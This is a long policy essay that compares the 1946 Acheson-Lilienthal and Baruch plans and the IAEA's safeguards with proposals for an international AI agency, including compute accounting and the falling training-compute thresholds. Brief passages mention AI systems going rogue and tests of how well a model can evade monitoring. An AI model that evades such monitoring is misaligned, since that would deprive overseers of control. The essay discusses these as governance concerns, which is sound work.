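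The opportunity for international control of atomic energy came soon after Hiroshima. On 3 October 1945 Truman sent Congress a message on atomic energy, and Time credited him with moving the discussion past the unreal question of whether to share the secret with the Russians. On 15 November the United States, Britain and Canada jointly called for international control. The Soviet Union joined them at the Moscow conference in December, and in January 1946, five months after the bombing, the new United Nations set up its Atomic Energy Commission, according to the chronology in Wu (1972), *The Baruch Plan*.

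Fear of the bomb was only one reason for this speed. James Byrnes, Truman's Secretary of State, first hoped that the American monopoly would make the Soviet Union easier to bargain with. Zaidi and Dafoe write that he took up a plan for control after he found that it did not. The shock also came with victory over Japan, so it was not simply frightening for Americans, 85 per cent of whom approved of the bombing in August. In September, Gallup wrote that the public associated the bomb with the end of the war and with useful atomic energy in future, despite the threat it posed.

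The mood in Washington turned against the Soviet Union in February and March 1946. News broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Kennan sent his "Long Telegram" from Moscow, which argued that Soviet hostility had deep roots and that friendly gestures would not remove it. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past the date they had agreed to leave, and Churchill gave his speech about an iron curtain across Europe. These events made the Soviet Union look like a worse partner for an agreement about atomic bombs, even though the bombs were no less dangerous.

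The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which came out that same March, was far more ambitious than anything else governments were discussing. The United Nations Charter imposed nothing so intrusive on its members, and nobody proposed similar controls for any other weapon. But the consultants had started work only in January, because secrecy had prevented almost all serious planning before Hiroshima. By the time the United States had a detailed plan, the conditions that made it thinkable were already disappearing.

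Much of the fear campaign therefore came late and was aimed at the wrong people. Urey's article appeared in January 1946, *One World or None* in March and "Mist of Death over New York" in 1947. The scientists tried to frighten the general public, whose views on the atomic secret barely changed, while the opportunity depended on a few dozen officials in Washington and what they thought of Stalin.

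### The shock of 2026

The idea of a window was tested in 2026, when AI companies disclosed that summer's hacking incidents. The news was hard to dismiss as campaigners' alarm because it came from the companies with the most to lose.

People close to the technology reacted quickly. OpenAI temporarily paused its own training, and before the end of July hundreds of employees at the leading companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. In September the subject reached the United Nations, and 22 countries joined a declaration. Scientists who had been asking for an international body for three years could now point to actual cases, as they did in their letter that October.

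Governments with power over the companies changed much less. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, rejected international governance of AI, as it had a year earlier, when Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the administration rejected centralised international control. The summer's incidents did not change its position. In September it produced an accord at the White House in which six large companies made voluntary commitments. The government could obtain these promises in weeks because they did not need a vote in Congress or another country's consent, and for the same reason a company can abandon them.

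The shock changed what people discussed and who was prepared to sign a warning, but it did not create a binding international obligation. After the bombings of 1945, the country with the lead in the technology itself proposed to put it under an international authority. Twenty-two countries can keep raising the subject at the United Nations, but they cannot inspect American data centres without American consent.

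The two shocks also differed in size. The bombing of Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people in a day, and nobody disputed what had caused the deaths. The incidents of 2026 killed no one, and a sceptic could blame them on poor computer security. No world war had just discredited normal diplomacy in 2026, and the great powers were not already building new institutions. An organised body of experts was the only condition Zaidi and Dafoe identify for 1945 that clearly held in 2026.

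A worse incident might create an opportunity to set up an international agency, but a severe shock can also lead to escalation. Within five months of the Soviet test of 1949, the American government decided to build a much larger bomb. If an AI system caused a disaster, some officials would want an international agency. Others would blame a rival country, or argue that only a more capable American model could defend against the next attack. Which of them prevailed would depend partly on whether anyone had a workable plan for an agency ready by then.

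## Ownership, inspection and standards: what an international agency could mean

Plans for an international AI agency range from an organisation that would build the most capable AI itself and forbid everyone else from trying, to an office that would only collect accident reports. The table lists six powers such an agency might have, starting with the one that would require member states to give up the most.

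| Power | What the agency does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Runs the dangerous activity itself and bars everyone else from it | The atomic authority proposed in 1946, which never came into being |
| Licensing | Decides who may carry on an activity, and on what conditions | National nuclear regulators |
| Inspection | Checks what states or companies declare, and looks for what they hide | IAEA safeguards |
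| Standard-setting | Writes rules that others apply | The International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Incident recording | Collects reports of failures so that others can learn from them | The IAEA's reporting system for nuclear power stations |
| Scientific assessment | Summarises what researchers know | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |

One agency can hold several of these powers. The IAEA inspects, publishes safety standards and collects incident reports, but it does not own or license power stations. The American plan of 1946 would have combined ownership, licensing and inspection in a single body.

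### The plan of March 1946

Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that prepared American policy on international control. In January 1946 the committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, of whom Oppenheimer was the only physicist. Another, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. The other three came from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric. The consultants visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos and spent seven weeks on what became the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

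Barnard and colleagues started from the idea most people had at the time, that nations should promise not to make bombs and let inspectors check. They gave it up mainly because they thought no inspectors could cope with national rivalry while governments ran the dangerous plants themselves. A country that wants electricity takes many of the same steps as one that wants bombs. Both need uranium, and both may build plants to enrich it or reactors that turn it into plutonium. An inspector in a government's plant might see nothing illegal until very late, and would have to guess what the government meant to do with the product. Each country would therefore fear its neighbours' plants and be tempted to cheat.

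Inspection would also have been an enormous job. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers. Inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists and probably students were working. Foreigners who questioned citizens of every rank would cause resentment anywhere, including in the United States. The consultants thought able people would not want such a dreary job. They also thought a purely policing agency would soon fall behind the science, which would make it hard for its staff to look for factories that used principles unknown to them.

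The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed changing what counted as a violation. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, and would do all the mining and refining. It would also own the enrichment plants, the reactors that made plutonium and the stockpiles, and only its staff could do research on atomic explosives. An inspector who found a uranium mine run by anyone else would not have to determine its purpose, because the mine itself would be illegal.

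The consultants' plan depended on uranium being indispensable. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium becomes useful only when uranium starts the process. The consultants' physics has held up well. Even a hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, so an authority that really controlled uranium would have controlled hydrogen bombs too.

Nations and companies would keep the activities the consultants considered safe. These included medical and scientific work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, in time, many power stations. The Authority would license the reactors and lease out their fuel, and the lease would give its engineers the right to enter. Although the Authority would own all the world's uranium, it would have only modest power over other sites. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take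 its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to let the inspectors in.

The consultants also planned for the possibility that the Authority would fail. They did not think it could defend its plants against the country hosting them, and expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token, so they wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs and would not be at a disadvantage. The drawback for the United States was that the Authority would have to build plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford abroad, including in countries that did not yet know how to build their own.

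In its covering letter, Acheson's committee, which included Groves, tried to reassure Americans that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when the Authority opened, only at some later stage. The committee estimated that the information needed for the negotiations might save a well-equipped country as much as a year in a five-year bomb programme. Soviet officials could read in the same letter that the American monopoly would continue for an unspecified time after they had signed.

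### The trouble with denatured fuel

The consultants' line between safe and dangerous activities relied heavily on "denatured" fuel. To denature uranium-235 or plutonium, an engineer mixes in another isotope of the same element. The mixture can still run a reactor but is much harder to turn into a bomb. The isotopes are chemically alike, so ordinary chemical processes cannot separate them. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a government that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs from it.

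Many readers took this to mean that scientists had found a fuel nobody could misuse. Groves called together twelve experts to correct them, and their statement appeared in a Department of State press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The twelve included Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas of Monsanto, who had both helped write the original plan. The group wrote that a plant to remove the denaturant would probably take one to three years to build and use. But if a country had secretly built one in advance, it would be unwise to count on even a year's warning.

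Zaidi and Dafoe go further and say that denaturing is not technically possible. This is too strong for uranium, because most nuclear power stations today run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, which nobody can make into a bomb without enriching it further. The criticism is fair for plutonium, since the United States exploded a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The consultants had expected the line between safe and dangerous to move, and they made the Authority responsible for redrawing it. However, withdrawing a licence from a country that depended on its reactors would have been much harder than refusing it in the first place.

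### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch knew little about atomic energy, but Congress trusted him, and the administration needed its support. Wu records that Baruch resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because it threatened to make him a "messenger boy". The consultants declined to work under him, partly so that they could still criticise him in public.

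Barnard and colleagues had said nothing about how to punish a country that broke the rules. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, they left this out deliberately, to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch made punishment central. In his speech of 14 June 1946, he asked for penalties fixed in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also proposed that none of the five permanent members of the Security Council could use its veto to protect an offender. He argued that a country which seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, leaving no time for a long debate.

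Zaidi and Dafoe report that Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, all thought the veto was irrelevant. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and no Security Council vote could force or prevent that. The three men were probably right that the clause on the veto would achieve little. It also gave the Soviet delegates a respectable objection, since they could say they were defending the United Nations Charter.

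Zaidi and Dafoe's second criticism is that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Wallace complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Baruch's text is more even-handed than this suggests, because he asked for early and complete information on the whole world's uranium and thorium. The idea was not originally his, since the consultants had already written that the Authority must begin with raw materials. But the United States had far less to lose from such a survey, and it could still have withdrawn afterwards and kept its bombs and factories.

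Baruch also left more room for private business than the consultants, who had wanted the Authority to do all the mining and refining itself. Baruch spoke of bringing ores under its "dominion", under arrangements that would vary by deposit, and of interfering as little as possible with existing companies. A mining company could therefore have kept digging uranium under supervision, which would have brought back some of the inspection problem that ownership was supposed to remove.

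Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply on 19 June. He wanted to start with a treaty banning atomic weapons, under which the United States would destroy its bombs within three months. Governments would punish violations under their own laws, and the veto would remain. One committee would work on sharing scientific information and another on ways to make countries comply. Wu points out that this was hardly a plan, because Gromyko was deliberately vague about how anyone would check that countries obeyed. At the end of July, in a private meeting reported in the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

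The Soviet side showed some inclination to move over the next six months, although the Department of Energy's historians write that neither side did. In October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. By December Gromyko agreed that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. He still refused to give up the veto over punishment, and nothing suggests that Stalin would have let foreigners own Soviet mines.

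### The vote and the failure

The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission held the final vote at 3.27 in the afternoon of 30 December 1946, at the UN's temporary home in Lake Success, New York (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). A cable sent that evening by the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), confirms the body, the date and the Soviet abstention. Zaidi and Dafoe instead place the vote in the Security Council. The Department of Energy dates it to 31 December, probably because that was the Commission's deadline for sending its report to the Security Council.

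The difference matters because the Commission could only recommend. No country had a veto there, and the report on principles it had adopted bound nobody. The Soviet Union did have a veto in the Security Council, which failed to agree on the report and sent the subject back to the Commission in March 1947. The Commission produced a second report that September, this time against a Soviet vote, and admitted in May 1948 that it had reached an impasse. The Soviet Union did not formally veto a resolution on the subject until that summer, when it blocked one approving the Commission's work. The General Assembly then endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, though the endorsement had no legal force, and suspended the talks in November 1949.

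One explanation is that Baruch was at fault. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, writes that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report but rejected Baruch's version at once. On this view, a negotiator who left the veto alone might have got further. Wu faults American officials more broadly for trusting a technically excellent plan and giving little thought to what the Soviet Union would need to accept it.

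The evidence about Stalin makes it hard to believe that better diplomacy would have been enough. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. This is a late recollection by an interested party, but it agrees with other evidence. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

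Zaidi and Dafoe's view that the failure was overdetermined also rests on two difficulties that any negotiators would have faced. Any handover had to proceed in stages, and each stage would have left one side exposed before the other had made a comparable concession. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have frightened Moscow, which regarded its secrecy as part of its defence. The United States, meanwhile, was shrinking its army fast, and many of its officials counted on the bomb to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. Baruch's changes probably had less effect on the outcome than on which government the rest of the world blamed for it.

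### The agency of 1957

The IAEA came out of a different proposal, which President Eisenhower made to the General Assembly in December 1953. He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissionable material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. This became known as Atoms for Peace, and the agency opened in Vienna in 1957. Disarmament was no longer a condition. By then geologists had found that uranium was more common than people had thought in 1946, so, as Summerscales notes, owning every mine was no longer realistic.

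Governments never gave the agency much material to distribute, and safeguards became its most important task. States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors check the accounts, take samples, attach seals and review camera recordings to make sure none has gone missing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. The five members the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and Russia, accept safeguards only where they choose.

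This is essentially the arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had rejected, in which nations control the dangerous plants and inspectors watch them. It is also far from what most of the atomic scientists' movement wanted. The Franck committee had suggested that inspectors might account for every pound of uranium, but in every country and as part of an agreement to stop the arms race. The IAEA has never had authority over the arsenals that the movement was founded to prevent.

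The International Atomic Energy Agency is structured more like what the Soviet delegation would accept by December 1946 than like anything Baruch proposed. Its board normally decides by majority vote, but it reports any state it finds in breach to the Security Council, where the veto applies. Both superpowers probably joined mainly because neither had to give up a mine, a factory or a bomb to do so.

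### What people want from an AI agency

The best-known request for an "IAEA for AI" came from a company, OpenAI. In a short essay published on 22 May 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The agency would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could release a model. It would not cover less capable models.

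The IAEA has no power like the last of these. It can report that plutonium is missing, but it cannot tell the United States when to switch on a reactor. The agency OpenAI proposed would also have had to start with the United States, because the most capable models were there, whereas the IAEA does most of its inspecting in countries without nuclear weapons. The three men borrowed the name of the 1957 body but gave their agency some of the licensing powers and the reach of the one proposed in 1946. It would not have taken anything out of private hands, so its inspectors would still have faced the problem that troubled Oppenheimer and his colleagues, which was that the purpose of a lawful project could change.

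In the same essay, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also suggested, in a passage readers often overlook, that governments might set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities could grow each year. A joint project could come close to the international ownership proposed in 1946, depending on whether it allowed competitors.

Altman has since described the agency in different ways. In a Washington Post article of July 2024, he called the IAEA one potential model, alongside a network of national AI safety institutes and the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses. He also wanted a coalition led by the United States. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that it would be disastrous to require government approval before companies released powerful models. Yet in New Delhi in February 2026 he again said that the world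 might need something like the IAEA, able to respond quickly to changing circumstances. These views are consistent only if the agency coordinates and inspects but does not license, which is a smaller role than he and his colleagues described in 2023.

António Guterres, then the UN Secretary-General, was also vague about what powers an agency should have. In June 2023 he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only member states could create one. A month later he gave the Security Council three possible models. The IAEA inspects, the International Civil Aviation Organization writes standards and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses science, so governments could agree with him without agreeing on what the agency would do.

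The advisory body he had appointed chose the least intrusive option. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), it recommended an international scientific panel rather than an agency, although it thought that states might need an agency with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew. The General Assembly created the panel, with 40 members, in August 2025. The panel can tell governments what researchers know about AI, but it cannot inspect laboratories.

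Other writers have proposed international ownership from the start. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single international laboratory to develop the most advanced AI, with member states banning everyone else from doing so. Companies could still build narrow systems for particular tasks. The plan closely resembles the Atomic Development Authority, including the division between a dangerous activity that the world would own in common and safe ones that it would leave free. But the consultants wanted to spread the dangerous plants among rival countries as insurance in case the agreement collapsed, whereas a single secure laboratory would then leave its host with a great advantage.

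An agency with a monopoly is different from a "CERN for AI", though people often confuse the two. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, has no monopoly, and physicists elsewhere may build any accelerator they can afford. A similar shared laboratory for AI could do valuable safety research, but it would not restrain anybody. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind seems to have had this in mind in February 2025, when he suggested pairing a CERN for advanced AI with a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

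The draft treaties against superintelligence would stop the dangerous work altogether. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal for a treaty led by the United States and China. Members would ban training any model with more than 10^24 operations, well below most estimates for GPT-4, and would gather AI chips into registered data centres that inspectors could monitor. They would also restrict research into more efficient training, which could let a developer build a dangerous model below the limit.

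Like the Gromyko Plan, such a treaty begins with a ban, but it also includes the verification that Gromyko left for later. It uses the consultants' best idea from 1946 by making a large cluster of unregistered chips a violation whatever its owner intended, just as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been. Some supporters are closer to Baruch on punishment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the institute, wrote in TIME in March 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike.

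Some AI proposals have no precedent in the atomic debate. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues took civil aviation as their main model. An international organisation would set minimum standards and certify countries, not companies, according to how well they regulated their own developers. Members would refuse to import AI products from countries that failed certification, and might refuse to export chips to them. The organisation would need few inspectors of its own, because countries would comply largely to keep their access to markets. This pressure would be strongest on countries that depend on trade in AI and weakest on a large country with its own chips and customers.

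In October 2026, about 400 scientists requested a containment standard and an incident register, both of which belong in the lower half of the scale. The body they wanted has powers closer to those of the aviation organisation than to those of the IAEA's inspectors, and it shares none of the powers of the 1946 Authority.

| Proposal | Strongest power | Nearest model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's essay, 2023 | Inspection, with limits on release | The IAEA by name, with some powers and the reach of 1946 |
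| Guterres, 2023 | Left open | 1957, or neither |
| UN scientific panel, 2025 | Scientific assessment | Neither |
| MAGIC, 2023 | Ownership | 1946 |
| "CERN for AI" | Shared research without a monopoly | Neither |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence, 2025 | Prohibition, with inspection | 1946, including parts of Gromyko's plan |
| Certification of countries, 2023 | Standard-setting, backed by trade | Neither |
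| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | Standard-setting and incident recording | Neither |

A modest agency can gain powers later. When the IAEA opened in 1957, its inspectors had almost nothing to inspect, and safeguards became a general obligation only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty thirteen years later. After inspectors learned in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme beside its declared plants, governments negotiated a protocol that gave inspectors wider access. An AI incident register might grow in the same way, but the IAEA took decades to grow. The United States and the Soviet Union also supported the IAEA mainly because it restrained other countries, whereas the scientists' register would have to begin with reports from American companies.

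## The case against an IAEA for AI, and the replies

Anyone who asks for an "IAEA for AI" takes it for granted that the IAEA works, and that AI shares the features that make it work. Spelled out, the proposal rests on six assumptions:

1. There is something physical to count.
2. States agree on the danger.
3. States gain something by joining.
4. When inspectors find a violation, somebody acts on it.
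5. The agency can keep pace with the technology.
6. Governments can reach the private companies that build the technology.

Between June 2023 and June 2025, critics attacked all six, mostly in short articles by specialists in nuclear or security policy. Some of their objections have grown stronger since then and others weaker. A few apply to the IAEA itself as much as to any agency modeled on it.

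### How safeguards work

Safeguards start with a state's declaration of its nuclear material. Inspectors check the declaration, and later reports and visits keep it up to date. The aim is to confirm that a state's declarations are "correct and complete", according to an IAEA statement that the Acronym Institute reproduces. Checking that a declaration is complete, with nothing left out, is much harder than checking that everything it lists is really there.

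Checking that a declaration is correct is a kind of stocktaking. According to Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), each facility lists its material by type, quantity, location and physical form, with any changes since the last report. Inspectors then count the fuel rods and containers of powder, take measurements, and compare the results with the state's figures and the operator's records, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

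How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on the "significant quantity". Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, quotes the official definition: the approximate amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out that somebody could make a bomb. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could divert that much between visits. The IAEA does this in 190 states with a core group of about 275 inspectors.

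Iraq showed what was wrong with this system. It had accepted safeguards and accurately reported the material it declared, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites. The agency admits in its official history, which the economist Tyler Cowen quotes in Marginal Revolution's *How effective was the IAEA?*, that the inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme for several years, perhaps a decade. They discovered it only in 1991, after Iraq had lost the Gulf War and had to let them in everywhere.

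In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to deal with undeclared activities. A state that accepts it must describe every part of its nuclear industry and give inspectors wider access, according to an IAEA text on Iran Watch. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) consider the changes after 1991 the most significant in the history of safeguards because they altered both the philosophy of verification and the inspectors' daily work. Inspectors used to check whether any declared material was missing, and now they also check whether everything they know about a country is consistent. They compare what the state reports with what they find on site and with outside information, including news reports, scientific papers and social media posts that the agency's software collects twice a day.

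Supporters of an IAEA for AI usually have the stronger, reformed system in mind, but that reform took a war to bring about and is still unfinished more than three decades later. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements that year, 137 had an Additional Protocol in force. The agency could conclude for only 75 of the 182 that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

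### Chips in place of uranium

Afina and Lewis (June 2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected that AI is mostly software and has nothing like plutonium or enriched uranium. Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without these materials, and their distinctive signatures allow routine inspections to detect even the tiniest trace. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, made an economic version of the objection. They described the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them.

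Supporters answer that an agency could count chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, housed in large buildings that use a lot of electricity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks this makes computing easier to monitor than nuclear technology. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he points out that there is only one TSMC and one ASML, but there are nine nuclear powers. The comparison is loose, since it sets the suppliers of one technology against the owners of the other's finished product, but he is right about the practical advantage. Inspectors at a handful of factories could record every advanced chip as it left, which no one could ever have done for uranium ore.

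Horowitz and Kahn knew about this concentration but did not expect it to last. Smugglers had already carried large numbers of Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls, and the controls give Chinese companies a reason to learn to make their own. Both points are stronger against a cartel than against a treaty. Exporters in a cartel would be trying to keep chips from a country that wants them, whereas a country that joined a treaty would have agreed to declare its chips, and inspectors could also watch its factories. The critics would still be right if China did not join.

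A harder problem is that inspectors cannot tell from a count of chips what the chips are being used for. They can estimate from the weight of a stock of plutonium how many bombs it might yield, but the same chips may answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model by the evening. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, therefore proposed tracking use as well as hardware. Each company would log all its work in chip-hours, with the type of chip, the model and the purpose, and publish the totals. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66 per cent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 per cent during one. They concede that the basic method would not stop a determined cheat, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

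If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, it is a large amount. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Six per cent of that is about $600 million, which would pay for roughly four training runs of 10^26 operations at two dollars an hour for an H100, a common Nvidia chip. Nuclear accountants have the same difficulty at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes a year, and an error of 1 per cent on that amount would be about 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA makes up for this with cameras, seals and samples. For AI, Mauricio Baker and colleagues, whom Krawec cites, have described six layers of verification, from security features inside the chips to protection for whistleblowers,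 but engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. She examined whether 24 of the agency's tools could have counterparts for AI, and the ones she rated most feasible are those that least need an agency. She rated a public database of open information about AI development as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission, and voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. She gave a low rating to compulsory inventories of data-centre hardware, because only a central body with legal powers could demand them. Inventories are the foundation of nuclear safeguards.

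### A significant quantity that shrinks

The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA can use the same figure for decades. Its figures for uranium have not changed since its first safeguards glossary in 1980. The corresponding figure for AI would be the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model, and that number falls whenever researchers find a more efficient way to train.

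Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast. They combined the results of 38 tests into one capability score for each of 179 models, and assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is the score, F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit from using more of them, and b is the quality of the training methods. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The number of operations needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This is a rough figure. It depends on a value of k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement at all to a factor of 50. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of three.

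Suppose a treaty requires inspection of every training run above 10^26 operations. The table shows how many operations it would later take to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today.

| Yearly improvement in methods | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

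A run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days if each achieved 40 per cent of its top speed. At the sixfold rate, the same result would take about 4,800 chips after one year and 800 after two. Over those two years, the electricity demand would fall from around 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide, to about one, which a large office building might use.

If plutonium behaved like this, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kilograms to 1.3 in the first year and to about 220 grams in the second. According to Moore, even a cut to 4 kilograms, the figure the US Department of Energy uses, would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so its members treat any such proposal as a political matter. It is hard to imagine such an agency dividing its main limit by six every year.

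The concern that a treaty's compute limit would miss capable models was hypothetical until 4 December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave data on how the company trains its models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 operations would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

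The next day backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since clusters too small for anyone to watch might soon be dangerous, if they were not already. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan had written about most models, not all, so the strongest may have taken more. Nesov guessed that a model that first took 3 × 10^26 operations would still need about 10^26 with the newest methods. His reply is sound, but the higher requirement would only delay the problem. If the compute needed kept falling sixfold a year, that model too would need less than 2 × 10^25 operations a year later.

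A lower limit on training compute would stay effective for longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be trained within that limit in a little over two and a half years. Inspectors would find it hard to enforce the treaty's restriction on research into more efficient training where that research consists of ideas. But many improvements must be tested in large experiments, so the compute limit would itself slow the efficiency gains that weaken it.

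Governments could also set a limit that falls on a fixed schedule, or let a technical body revise it, as the consultants of 1946 wanted for the line between safe and dangerous activities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that the amount of monitored compute must either grow over time or be large from the beginning. The small number of chipmakers mostly helps with monitoring a large amount from the beginning. Inspectors could hardly search the world for a secret cluster of 800 chips, but a government would struggle to assemble one if every chip had a registered owner from the day it left the factory. Chips sold before registration began would remain a gap.

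Another possibility is to measure the models instead of the compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI suggested that companies set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. They would cross each limit only once they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. A limit on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

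Anthropic would rather combine tests of what a finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the company's AI research AI already performs. Better training methods make a limit measured in computing operations obsolete, but not these tests. But nobody can run them from outside the building, and a government that refused entry could hide the results far more easily than it could hide a data centre.

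### Agreement on the danger

*Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) raised a political difficulty that monitoring equipment would not remove. Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, argued in June 2023 that states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. With AI, he wrote, nobody had yet established a credible path to the destruction of the world. Afina and Lewis wrote the same month that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk.

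The hacking incidents and cryptographic discoveries of 2026 have given ministers more evidence, showing one way AI could do serious damage across borders. They do not show that it could end human life. Afina and Lewis could reasonably maintain their position, since they had already accepted that dependence on AI might make critical infrastructure vulnerable without threatening human survival.

However, an agency may not need agreement on the risk of extinction. Brundage observes that hardly anyone wants AI systems to go rogue or to help people make biological weapons, and he would begin with minimum standards against dangers like these. States with very different views of superintelligence could agree to those standards. He admits that rules acceptable to everyone may cover only the most obvious risks.

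The history of the IAEA also supports Stewart's argument less than one might expect. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency at the University of Vienna, wrote *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* shortly after the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. She writes that it is too simple to say that Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several of the people who shaped early nuclear policy believed that they could not prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower proposed an agency partly to make nuclear technology respectable and to claim American leadership in it.

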